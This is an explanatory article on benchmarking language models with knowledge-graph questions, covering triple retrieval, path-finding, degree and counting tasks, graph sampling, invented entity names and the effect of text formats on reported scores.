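# Knowledge-graph questions as a test of retrieval, path-finding and counting in language models

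## Knowledge graphs and how a model is questioned about one

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, which are named things such as countries, people, films or languages. Each link records how one entity relates to another, for example that a person directed a film or that a country belongs to a league. Search engines, online shops and banks keep such graphs. Researchers also use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They show a model a graph, or let it search one, and then ask whether the graph contains a particular fact, how two entities connect, which entity has the most links, or how many links of some kind there are. A short program can compute the correct answers from the graph, so the questions are easy to write and mark.

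*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its current use to 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph. Airbnb, Amazon, Microsoft and many others followed with their own. People still dispute the definition. Hogan and colleagues define it broadly as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes stand for entities and whose edges stand for relations between them. Some graphs also hold general rules, such as "all capitals are cities", from which software can derive facts that nobody entered. Questions of the kind above need only the entities and relations.

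### Triples and the worked graph

A knowledge graph records each fact as a triple, written (subject, relation, object). *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025), the most direct test of language models on questions about knowledge graphs, gives the example (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, uses the same unit in its format for linked data. Its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples, so no triple can occur twice and the order in which they are written doesn't change the graph. That order may still affect a language model, which reads the triples as a sequence of text.

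Here is a small knowledge graph about invented countries, the worked graph:

- (Arvenia, borders, Belmora)
- (Arvenia, borders, Corlund)
- (Arvenia, member of, Northern League)
- (Belmora, borders, Corlund)
- (Belmora, member of, Northern League)
- (Corlund, official language, Tesh)
- (Dravia, member of, Northern League)
- (Dravia, official language, Tesh)
- (Estoria, diplomatic relation, Dravia)
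- (Estoria, member of, Harbour Pact)
- (Fenwick, diplomatic relation, Estoria)
- (Fenwick, member of, Northern League)

The twelve triples connect nine entities (six countries, a league, a pact and a language) through four relations. The countries are fictional, so a model cannot answer questions about them from memory, as it might for France.

Every triple has a direction, from its subject to its object. The triple (Estoria, diplomatic relation, Dravia) is an outgoing link for Estoria and an incoming link for Dravia. The relation itself may hold in both directions. If Arvenia borders Belmora, then Belmora borders Arvenia, but the worked graph contains a triple only for the first fact. Graph-builders who want both triples have to enter both; Hogan and colleagues, for example, represent a two-way bus route as two links, one each way. A missing triple also doesn't mean that a fact is false.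 The worked graph lists no official language for Fenwick, but Fenwick may still have one. So when a tester asks whether a triple is in the graph, a model that answers yes because it inferred a true but unrecorded fact is wrong.

The degree of an entity is the number of links it has. Belmora is the subject of two triples and the object of one, so its outgoing degree is 2, its incoming degree is 1 and its total degree is 3. Its neighbours, the entities at the other end of those links, are Corlund, the Northern League and Arvenia. Belmora has as many neighbours as links, but an entity can have fewer neighbours than links. Two countries that share a border and also have diplomatic relations are joined by at least two links, but each is a single neighbour of the other.

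A hop is one step along a link from an entity to its neighbour, and a path is a chain of hops. Fenwick to Estoria to Harbour Pact is a path of two hops, both from subject to object. Markowitz and colleagues also allow a path to cross a link backwards, from object to subject. In the worked graph, no triple has Arvenia as its object, so a path that follows the direction of the links cannot reach it. With backward steps allowed, Fenwick connects to Arvenia in two hops through the Northern League, to which both belong.

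The number of hops does not always match the number of facts a person would count. "Jeff Probst was married to Shelley Wright in 1996" involves two people and a year, but a triple can link only two entities. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how Freebase, a large public graph that many older tests use, creates an artificial entity for the marriage and links the people and the date to it. Getting from one spouse to the other then takes two hops. Comparing "two-hop questions" across graphs therefore requires knowing how each graph stores such facts.

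A subgraph consists of some of the entities in a larger graph and some of the triples that link them. In the worked graph, Arvenia, Belmora and Corlund form a subgraph with the three "borders" triples. Testers usually cut subgraphs out of very large graphs, and the cut can change the right answer. As Markowitz and colleagues point out, knowing how many countries France borders doesn't help if the subgraph contains only some of those borders.

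### A stored graph and a graph in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model to respond to. The model processes it as tokens, which Anthropic describes as the smallest units of a language model, such as words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines the context window as the text a model can look back on as it writes, and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. A fact in an answer can therefore come from the context window or from training. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) calls knowledge from training "parametric knowledge".

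Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, often at length, before they answer. OpenAI describes this working as internal reasoning tokens. It helps with questions about graphs because following a chain or keeping a tally takes several steps, and a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write down the intermediate results. The seven models that Markowitz and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what a reasoning model of 2026 can do.

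In the older way of testing, the graph stays outside the model, in a database, largely because the graphs are too big to fit in a prompt. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) used two extracts of Freebase, one with 14.2 million facts about 2.2 million entities and the other with 22.4 million facts. Wikidata, the volunteer-edited graph that supplies data to Wikipedia, had grown to about 16 billion triples by 2025. Markowitz and colleagues needed about 2,645 tokens for a prompt listing 200 triples, or about 13 tokens per triple. At that rate, even the smaller Freebase extract would take nearly 190 million tokens.

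Lan and colleagues, who survey this older work, begin with questions that a single fact answers, such as "Who was the nominee of The Jeff Probst Show?" A system must first work out which entity in the database the question is about. It then either translates the question into a formal query for the database to run, or retrieves the part of the graph around that entity and picks the answer from there. Every step is more difficult for complex questions. To find the first wife of the TV producer nominated for the same show, a system has to find the show's nominees, check which one is a TV producer, look up his marriages and compare their dates. The number of candidate facts also grows exponentially with each hop away from the starting entity.

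In *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the language model itself calls a search tool that returns the links into or out of the entities it names, reads the result, and decides where to look next. For the question "What is the state capital where the major export is Apple trees?" the route runs from the apple tree through one of Freebase's artificial entities to Washington, and from there to Olympia. At each step the model has to pick the useful link from among others that do not lead to the answer. Tests on stored graphs, such as the well-known WebQSP, give a single score for the whole process. A wrong answer may mean that the system started from the wrong entity, chose the wrong link, never fetched the decisive triple, or fetched it and misread it, and the cause cannot be identified from the score alone.

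The newer method removes the search by putting everything the answer depends on in the prompt. A tester writes in a small graph, typically a subgraph of a few dozen to a few hundred triples, and adds an instruction such as the one Markowitz and colleagues use, that the model "must rely exclusively on the information presented" there. The model still has to find the triples that bear on the question, chain together those that share an entity, and count without skipping or repeating any. A failure must come from one of these steps, which leaves far fewer possible causes. The worked graph is a small example of this kind of test.

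A question tests how well a model reads a graph only if the prompt contains the answer, so the tester has to check that it does. Canedo built subgraphs of 50 Wikidata triples for 125 questions from two existing collections and tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on them. In one collection, 76 of 82 subgraphs contained the correct answer, and the models scored 0.710 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. In the other, only 16 of 43 did, and the models scored 0.270. The second collection also asks for longer chains and longer lists of answers, so missing facts do not explain the whole gap.

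The prompt test leaves out the step of choosing which facts to fetch from the graph. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists retrieving relevant facts from large graphs among the key technical challenges in giving models background knowledge this way. In Canedo's experiments, replacing about half of the 50 triples in the prompt with unrelated facts moved the score by only 0.003, as long as the triples needed for the answer stayed. When an unrelated subgraph replaced the right one altogether, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. With no facts at all they scored 0.299, so the score that remained after the swap came mostly from memory. For questions like these, retrieving the right triples matters far more than keeping out irrelevant ones.

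That finding does not carry over to every kind of question. The answer to each of Canedo's questions lies at the end of a particular chain, so the other triples are irrelevant. But if the question is which entity has the most links, each triple adds one to some entity's total, and dropping or adding a few can change the answer. Being good at ignoring irrelevant facts does not help a model with such questions.

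Some search tests leave out counting instead. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) excludes it from its main question set, on the grounds that the language model can typically do the counting once the search has returned all the relevant paths. This is a reasonable way to measure search alone, but it assumes that the model can count, which can be tested directly by putting a graph in the prompt. A model that miscounts links in its prompt will also miscount links it has retrieved, unless it has the database do the counting.

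### Four questions on the worked graph

Four kinds of question recur in tests that put the graph in the prompt. On the worked graph they might read as follows.

- Triple retrieval, which asks whether a given triple is in the graph: is (Corlund, member of, Northern League) there?
- Shortest path, which asks for the shortest chain of links between two entities: how does Corlund connect to Estoria in the fewest hops, if steps may go in either direction?
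- Highest-degree node, which asks for the entity with the most links: which entity has the highest total degree?
- Aggregation, which asks for a count of links or neighbours that meet a condition: how many incoming links of type "member of" does the Northern League have?

Each of the four has a single correct answer, which a reader can find by hand in the twelve lines above.

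## What each kind of question demands

Aggregation comes in two versions. Markowitz and colleagues ask how many links of a given relation an entity has in a given direction, and how many of an entity's neighbours have an outgoing link of a given relation. In the worked graph, the Northern League has four neighbours: Arvenia, Belmora, Dravia and Fenwick. Only Arvenia and Belmora have an outgoing "borders" link, so the second count is two. Arvenia has two such links but is one neighbour, so it counts once. Treating the two versions separately gives five tasks to compare.

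### Five tasks on a graph of 200 triples

The table below uses a graph of 200 triples, the size that Markowitz and colleagues gave their models, and assumes 100 entities. Each triple links two entities, so an entity has four links on average, two outgoing and two incoming. The figures assume a reader who can look up all of an entity's links at once, as if the graph were indexed. The two counting questions concern an entity with ten links, each to a different neighbour. The path is three hops long, and every entity on it has exactly four links.

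| Task | Triples to read | Rounds of lookup that must follow one another | What to keep track of | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | about 2 | 1 | nothing beyond the question | 2 |
| Counting links of one relation | up to 10 | 1 | one running total | 11 (0 to 10) |
| Counting neighbours with a property | up to 30 | 2 | ten neighbours and one total | 11 (0 to 10) |
| Shortest path | up to 52 | 3 | every entity reached, and from where | 9,506 |
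| Highest-degree node | 200 | 1, then a comparison | a total for each of 100 entities | 100 |

For triple retrieval, the reader checks the subject's outgoing links. For the neighbour count, the reader checks ten links and then two outgoing links for each of the ten neighbours. The path search starts with four links to four entities. Each of those has three new links, and so does each of the twelve entities reached next, for a total of 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 links. A three-hop path passes through two of the other 98 entities in a particular order, so there are 98 × 97 possible chains. In real graphs, links are spread less evenly. A hub such as the Northern League shortens many paths but adds a long list of links to check in a single round.

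A model reading a prompt has no index for looking up an entity's links. If the triples are sorted by subject, as in the edge lists of Markowitz and colleagues, an entity's outgoing links are listed together but its incoming links are scattered, so counting the incoming links means going through all 200 triples. The order matters even more when the question asks for the highest-degree node. The model can find the highest outgoing degree by finishing one entity before starting the next, keeping only the current total and the best so far. Finding the highest incoming degree requires keeping up to 100 totals at once. The two questions differ by one word, so comparing them isolates the effect of keeping many totals.

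Triple retrieval is the baseline, because a model that cannot find a stated fact will fail the other tasks whatever its other abilities. Counting links adds a running total, and counting neighbours adds a second round of lookup that depends on the first. Finding the shortest path adds more rounds and a choice of direction in each. A tester can check whether a model can follow a chain, without also testing whether it can search for one, by naming the relations in the question, as in "Fenwick has a diplomatic relation with one country. Which pact does that country belong to?" Answering this takes two rounds, from Fenwick to Estoria and from Estoria to the Harbour Pact, with no choice of direction in either.

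Having many possible answers makes guessing harder only if the answers are about equally common. Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a small language model on graph tasks and capped how often any one answer could occur. Always giving the most common answer would score 50% on yes/no questions, 15% on an entity's outgoing degree and 5% on the number of links in the whole graph. They introduced the caps because 82% of the graphs in an earlier test contained a loop, so a model could do well on "is there a loop?" by always answering yes. For shortest paths, they let no length make up more than 15% of the answers, and the lists of entities rarely repeated. The entities on a path are therefore much harder to guess than its length.

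### Sorting tasks by the size of network they need

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, worked out how large a transformer has to be to solve a graph task without error. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists in successive layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the length of each list. In every layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of the lists at other positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. They assume that the small networks can compute anything, so the only limit is how much information attention can carry between positions. The edges in their graphs have no directions or relation names.

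They put tasks into three classes:

- Retrieval tasks include checking whether two entities are linked, finding an entity's degree, and counting all the entities or links.
- Parallelisable tasks include checking whether any path connects two entities and whether the graph contains a loop.
- Search tasks include finding the length of the shortest path between two entities.

The argument starts with a one-layer network. Each entity has a list of numbers that barely overlaps with any other entity's, and a link's representation combines the lists of its two entities. The question "is Corlund linked to Tesh?" then has the same representation as a link between Corlund and Tesh. Attention scores every position by its similarity to the question, and a link with both entities right scores about twice as high as a link with one right. The formula that turns scores into weights exaggerates such gaps,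 so almost all the weight goes to the matching link and the question itself. If no link matches, nearly all the weight goes to the question, so the network can distinguish the two cases. The width needed grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

The same layer can find an entity's degree, the number of links it has. When the question names one entity, attention gives equal weight to each of that entity's d links, the entity's own position and the question's position, so each gets 1/(d + 2). The question's position contributes a 1 to the average and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 1/(d + 2). The final small network works out d from this value. Corlund has three links, so its average is 1/5.

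A single narrow layer cannot find paths, and the proof uses a puzzle about two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a list of r zeros and ones, and they want to know whether any position has a one in both lists. By a known theorem, they must exchange at least r bits to be sure. Take a graph with r routes from a start to an end, where each route has one link that exists only if Alice has a one in that position and another that exists only if Bob does. The start connects to the end exactly when some position has a one in both lists. If a narrow layer could detect this connection, Alice could compute her part of the layer's weighted averages and send it to Bob in fewer than r bits, which the theorem rules out. So the total width has to grow almost in proportion to the size of the graph. Adding a detour one hop longer than the routes makes this a shortest-path question, with the answer 4 if some route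 is complete and 5 if none is.

Adding layers overcomes the limit. A network can check whether two entities are connected by repeatedly merging linked entities into larger groups, and the number of layers this needs grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. For shortest path, Sanford and colleagues give a construction of similar depth, but its width must exceed the square root of the graph's size. Extra width can also make up for fewer layers. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that, on dense graphs, a network with a fixed number of layers can check connectivity if its width grows linearly with the graph's size, and that slower growth is not enough.

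Sanford and colleagues prove that one narrow layer is enough for retrieval tasks but not for connectivity, loops or shortest paths. Their claim that narrow networks need logarithmic depth for parallelisable tasks depends on an unproved conjecture about how quickly many small computers can tell one large ring from two half-size rings. Their construction for search tasks is larger than the one for parallelisable tasks, but they do not prove that it has to be. These results describe how the required network size grows with the graph. A graph with 100 entities and 200 links is small next to a large language model, which has dozens of layers and a width in the thousands, so the theory does not imply that such a model will fail on it.

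Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on the tasks, and the scores did not follow the classes. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained further on 1,000 examples of each task, reached 92.8% on shortest path but only 68.8% on degree. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples, scored 97.2% on shortest path and 91.7% on degree. They point out that training may not find a network that can do a task, even if one exists. The test graphs, from the GraphQA benchmark, were small, and the path question asked only for a length, which probably made it easier.

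For a tester, the weak point of the classification is that it puts checking a link and counting links in the same class. In the one-layer construction, the averages for three and four links are 1/5 and 1/6, which are easy to tell apart, but those for 40 and 41 links are 1/42 and 1/43, which differ by about 0.0006. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that reading off the exact count this way takes a small network whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text, a requirement that disappears if the small networks can compute any function. Sanford and colleagues also leave the highest-degree node and the neighbour count out of their classes.

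### Sorting tasks by how much information must cross the text

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) separate looking up from counting by what the later part of a prompt needs from the earlier part, wherever the prompt is cut. The later part can use a short summary, which the model has to prepare without knowing what comes later, and a few tokens read directly from the earlier part. A task is easy if a fixed amount of both is enough however long the text becomes, and hard otherwise.

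Looking up one item is easy because reading one token directly is enough. Deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros, a simple form of counting, is hard because the summary has to include a running total. That total takes 8 bits for 200 items and grows slowly with length. Deciding whether a path exists between two entities is also hard, and the proven minimum number of bits grows much faster. The best method known to Schnabel and colleagues is to carry over the whole earlier part. In their experiments, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models did well on the easy tasks at every size and failed on fairly small versions of the hard ones.

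Schnabel and colleagues prove that written working can break any solvable hard task into easy steps. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard tasks, though they used a great many tokens. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how many tokens are necessary. The minimum grows in proportion to the length of the list for the ones-and-zeros task, and to the number of links for path existence. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in line with these minimums, and accuracy fell sharply when the token budget was too small. Following a chain in which each item points to the next needs working in proportion to the chain's length, however long the surrounding text is.

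A reasoning model should therefore need about as much working to answer the question about Fenwick's pact in a graph of 2,000 triples as in one of 200, but about ten times as much to search for an unknown path. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a slightly higher minimum for deciding whether a path exists in a simplified transformer: the number of links times the logarithm of the number of entities. For the graph in the table, that is about 1,300 tokens, up to a constant factor. A model can match this minimum by writing out a search that visits every entity one hop away, then every entity two hops away, and so on.

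### Other classifications and the orders they predict

Markowitz and colleagues sort their five tasks by how much of the graph each one involves: retrieval, paths, local aggregation around one entity, aggregation over two hops, and global analysis to find the highest-degree node. Sanford and colleagues also distinguish local from global tasks in discussing their experiments, but they count shortest path as global. Whether a path question is global depends on the path's length, since a two-hop path stays close to both its ends while a five-hop path may cross most of the graph.

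Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, object that such criteria are ad hoc. They sort tasks by the kind of algorithm that solves them, which can be enumeration (going through every candidate), exploration (trying routes and backing out of dead ends) or intuition (making the best-looking choice at each step, as greedy algorithms do). Since one problem can have several solutions, they gave reasoning models each task on 300 random graphs, had another model label the method in each answer, and asked three postgraduates to check a sample. They kept nine tasks on which the method was fairly clear. These include finding the maximum degree, as an easy enumeration task, but not shortest path, which all three methods can solve.

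The label "easy" means that a computer program needs few operations to answer the question, and a program can find the highest degree in one pass. If questions were sorted by the share of the graph they involve, the same question would probably be among the hardest. *Characterizing Knowledge Graph Tasks in LLM Benchmarks Using Cognitive Complexity Frameworks* (Todorovikj, Meyer and Martin, 2025) instead applies three frameworks from cognitive psychology to an existing set of tasks to find demands that are rare in the set.

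| Basis for sorting | Expected order, easiest first | Tasks without a place |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network (Sanford and colleagues) | triple retrieval and counting links together, then shortest path | counting neighbours, highest-degree node |
| Information crossing the text (Schnabel and colleagues) | triple retrieval, then counting links, then shortest path | counting neighbours, highest-degree node |
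| Share of the graph involved (Markowitz and colleagues) | triple retrieval and counting links, then counting neighbours, then highest-degree node | shortest path, which depends on length |
| Type of algorithm (Zhang and colleagues) | no order between types; highest-degree node is easy within its type | the other four |

The orders in the table are inferred from each scheme, and Markowitz and colleagues do not present theirs as a ranking. The schemes in the first two rows differ on whether counting links belongs with triple retrieval. To test this, a tester can ask both kinds of question about the same graphs and vary the size of the count. If counting is a kind of lookup, its accuracy should stay close to that of triple retrieval as the count rises. If the difficulty lies in keeping a running total, the gap should widen.

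## Preparing the graph: sampling, names and text format

The way a tester samples a graph, names its entities and writes it out as text can change a score even when the model and the kind of question stay the same. Markowitz and colleagues sampled the graphs for their counting questions differently from the graphs for their other questions, so their scores on the two groups can't be compared directly.

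### Sampling

Markowitz and colleagues started from the Countries graph, an extract from Wikidata. It covers 3,552 countries, including historical ones, and 27,226 related entities such as languages and significant events, in 63,313 triples with 211 relations. For every question they cut out a new subgraph in four steps:

1. Choose one or more starting entities, the seeds.
2. For each seed, take every triple whose subject and object both lie within a fixed number of hops of it (the radius), and merge the results.
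3. Remove entities that have fewer links than a set minimum.
4. Delete triples at random until 200 remain.

The worked graph can be sampled with Belmora as the only seed and a radius of two hops in either direction. Estoria and the Harbour Pact lie further away, so the three triples that mention them drop out and nine remain. Fenwick is left with one link, its membership of the Northern League, so a minimum of two links removes it and leaves eight triples. The Northern League had four incoming "member of" links in the full graph but has three in the sample, so the tester has to count them in the sample to avoid marking a correct reply wrong.

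Markowitz and colleagues used ten seeds, a radius of one hop and a minimum of one link for triple retrieval, shortest path and highest-degree node. That minimum removes nothing, since any entity that appears in a triple has at least one link. They used one seed, a radius of two hops and a minimum of two links for the two counting tasks. A ten-seed graph combines ten neighbourhoods of about 20 triples each, and some of them may not connect to the others. A one-seed graph comes from one connected neighbourhood without most of the entities that have only one link, so it should contain more groups of similar links to count.

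The seven models averaged 0.862 on triple retrieval and 0.423 on counting links. Some of that gap may come from differences in the graphs rather than the questions, and the two effects can't be separated using the published scores. A tester can avoid this problem by asking all five kinds of question about each sampled subgraph. Sampling around several seed nodes with a radius of two should provide both the ends of a path and enough links to count.

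Random deletion can also disconnect a graph, which matters most for path questions. To keep a path intact, Markowitz and colleagues take two seeds as its ends and find the shortest paths between them in the full Countries graph. They add the entities along one of those paths as extra seeds and keep its triples when they prune. Since the sample is part of the full graph, it cannot contain a shorter path than the one they kept.

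Markowitz and colleagues drew 100 subgraphs for each of the five tasks, wrote one question about each subgraph, and made a second copy of every question with invented names. With five text formats, each model received 5,000 prompts. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Nova Lite and Nova Pro from Amazon. An answer scored 1 if it matched a correct answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that the design covers one subject and one graph size and leaves out numbers and dates, which many real knowledge graphs contain.

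### Real names, invented names and new facts

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, measured how much knowledge remembered from training can raise a model's score. They asked three of Alibaba's Qwen models questions from March 2024 about films and sport, with no reference material in the prompt.

| Model | End of training data | Films | Sport | Fast-changing facts in sport |
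|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

Lin and colleagues argue that better reasoning cannot explain the rise. They cite the newest model's rating on LMArena, a ranking based on human votes, which was only 6.7% above the oldest model's. The sevenfold rise in scores on questions about fast-changing facts is better evidence, because a model cannot use reasoning to work out the result of a match played after its training data ended. Percentages mean little on a scale like LMArena's, where the newest model's 84-point lead means it would win about 62% of head-to-head votes against the oldest.

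The usual remedy is to replace real names with invented ones (pseudonymisation). Markowitz and colleagues prepared 700 invented country names, 100 from a name generator and 600 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen to sound plausible so that the text would still read naturally. The models scored 0.385 on average with real names and 0.383 with invented ones. With invented names, scores fell by at most 0.020 on four of the five tasks and rose from 0.124 to 0.155 on the highest-degree node task.

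They attribute this to sampling, which had already made memory useless because cutting the graph changes the right answers. They also suggest that familiar names may have led models to name a well-connected country from memory, which would explain the better scores on highest-degree node with invented names. Although the averages were nearly equal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.472 to 0.502 with invented names, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.383 to 0.357.

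The explanation fits counting questions better than path questions. The correct path is a shortest path in the full Countries graph, so a model's memory of the real countries can still lead to it. With JSON-LD, one of the five text formats, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 23 of the 100 path questions correctly with real names and 5 with invented ones. Testers therefore have the most reason to replace the names when they ask about paths.

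Telling the model to use only the facts provided is an easier safeguard against answers from memory. In Canedo's experiments, this instruction cut the score from 0.299 to 0.035 when the prompt held no facts, and from 0.231 to 0.005 when it held an unrelated subgraph. So the models largely obeyed, although the prompts with and without the instruction also asked for different answer layouts. The experiment cannot show whether a model ignores its memory when the right facts are in the prompt, because then the remembered answer and the answer in the text are the same.

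The instruction can also distort a comparison. Canedo first compared a prompt containing a graph and the strict instruction against a prompt with neither, and concluded that the graph hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions. Canedo later retracted that finding. When both prompts had the same instruction, the graph helped on one- to three-hop questions, and the four-hop result was inconclusive.

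Another remedy is to use facts that are newer than the model. Lin and colleagues collected scientific papers published after the models' training data ended, had a language model extract a knowledge graph from them, and generated 2,869 questions about artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics. Four models asked directly, without the papers, still answered 23% to 44% of the questions correctly. Many of the correct answers were to questions that general reasoning can answer. On the artificial intelligence papers, for instance, Qwen2.5 72B got 68% of the "what if" questions right but only 16% of the ordinary questions that chain several facts.

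New facts stay new only until the next model is trained, so the tester has to keep rebuilding the questions. Software that extracts a graph from text also misses some facts. In a separate check, the method that Lin and colleagues used recovered about 71% of the facts that people had verified in the documents. Invented names do not go out of date, but a model might still recognise a country from its pattern of links. Inventing the whole graph, as in the worked graph, removes both problems, though its links may not resemble those of a real graph.

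Replacement names can give answers away too. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) tested models on 49 graph tasks in which numbers stand for the entities. One task asks for the largest set of pairs between two groups of entities, and its original numbering always put one whole group before the other. Models with extra training on such tasks appear to have learned this pattern, and their accuracy dropped when Herbst and colleagues shuffled the numbers. Renaming entities "Entity 1", "Entity 2" and so on in sampling order would create a similar clue. The seeds would get the lowest numbers and, because the sampling collects links around them, would also tend to have the most links. Assigning the names at random avoids this.

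### Writing the graph as text

Markowitz and colleagues wrote each subgraph in five formats. The examples below use the first five triples of the worked graph. A triple list puts one triple on each line, in order of subject and then relation:

```
(Arvenia, borders, Belmora)
(Arvenia, borders, Corlund)
(Arvenia, member of, Northern League)
(Belmora, borders, Corlund)
(Belmora, member of, Northern League)
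```

JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, names each subject once and groups its links under their relations:

```
{
  "Arvenia": {
    "borders": ["Belmora", "Corlund"],
    "member of": ["Northern League"]
  },
  "Belmora": {
    "borders": ["Corlund"],
    "member of": ["Northern League"]
  }
}
```

RDF Turtle is a W3C standard for linked data. In the version that Markowitz and colleagues used, every entity and relation has a code, and a label gives its name. After a few opening lines that define abbreviations, the same five triples become:

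```
ex:R1 a rdf:Property ; rdfs:label "borders" .
ex:R2 a rdf:Property ; rdfs:label "member of" .
ex:1 a ex:Country ; rdfs:label "Arvenia" ;
  ex:R1 ex:2, ex:3 ; ex:R2 ex:4 .
ex:2 a ex:Country ; rdfs:label "Belmora" ;
  ex:R1 ex:3 ; ex:R2 ex:4 .
ex:3 a ex:Country ; rdfs:label "Corlund" .
ex:4 a ex:Organization ; rdfs:label "Northern League" .
```

A reader has to find out what ex:1, ex:R1 and ex:2 stand for to learn from this text that Arvenia borders Belmora. Of the other two formats, YAML groups links as JSON does but uses indentation and dashes instead of brackets and quotation marks. JSON-LD, the W3C's way of writing linked data in JSON, uses codes and labels as Turtle does and needs even more punctuation.

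| Text format | Mean prompt length in tokens | Mean score, real names | Mean score, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple list | 2,645 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| YAML | 2,903 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| JSON | 4,505 | 0.419 | 0.413 |
| RDF Turtle | 8,171 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 0.342 | 0.333 |

Markowitz and colleagues name JSON as the best format overall, with the triple list second, but the lead is too small to mean much. JSON is ahead by 0.007 with real names and behind by 0.004 with invented ones, and its prompts are 70% longer than the triple list's. The drop to Turtle and JSON-LD is much larger, at about 0.07. They suggest two causes, the codes and the length of the prompt. Both formats have codes and long prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

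The paper's appendix prints an example prompt for each format, and each prompt begins by describing the format. The descriptions for two formats are swapped, so the triple list is described as JSON and the JSON as a list of edges. This does not affect the scores if the mistake is only in the appendix, but if the models received the swapped descriptions, both formats may have scored lower than they should have. The benchmark's released code should show which descriptions the models received, and it is worth checking before drawing conclusions from the scores for these two formats.

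The averages also combine models that behave differently. The next table gives each model's mean score over the five tasks and over both real and invented names.

| Model | Triple list | YAML | JSON | RDF Turtle | JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
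| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nova Lite | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Nova Pro | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with Turtle, Nova Pro with JSON-LD, Llama 3.3 70B and Nova Lite with JSON, and the other three models with the triple list. Most of these leads are very small. Turtle and JSON-LD had a clearer effect, lowering four models' scores by 0.08 to 0.17 but making little difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Nova Pro. In a test using only JSON-LD, GPT-4o mini would seem far weaker than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with a triple list it would seem stronger.

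Each of the two unusual format preferences came from a single task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.615 with Turtle and 0.360 with JSON on the highest-degree node task, but it did better with JSON over the other four tasks together. Nova Pro scored 0.445 with JSON-LD and 0.130 with the triple list on the shortest path task, but it did better with the triple list over the other four together. The best format therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

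### Sentences, groups and separators

In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT answered questions more accurately when given facts as triples than as sentences, even though most of its training text consists of sentences. They tested it on 2,000 questions about Wikidata. It scored 16.4% with no facts and 50.8% with the triples that led to each answer, listed in random order. It scored 23.3% when fixed rules turned those triples into sentences and 21.1% when a text-generating model did so.

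The rewriting might have lost some facts, so Dai and colleagues also ran a test that started from text. They asked 800 one-hop questions about human-written Wikipedia passages whose facts annotators had already recorded as triples. GPT-4o answered 73.4% correctly from the triples and 29.2% from the passages. On three-hop questions, the figures were 19.4% and 12.7%. These gaps probably overstate the advantage of triples, because the researchers generated the questions from the triples, so the wording was initially similar, and they marked answers by how closely the text resembled the expected answer.

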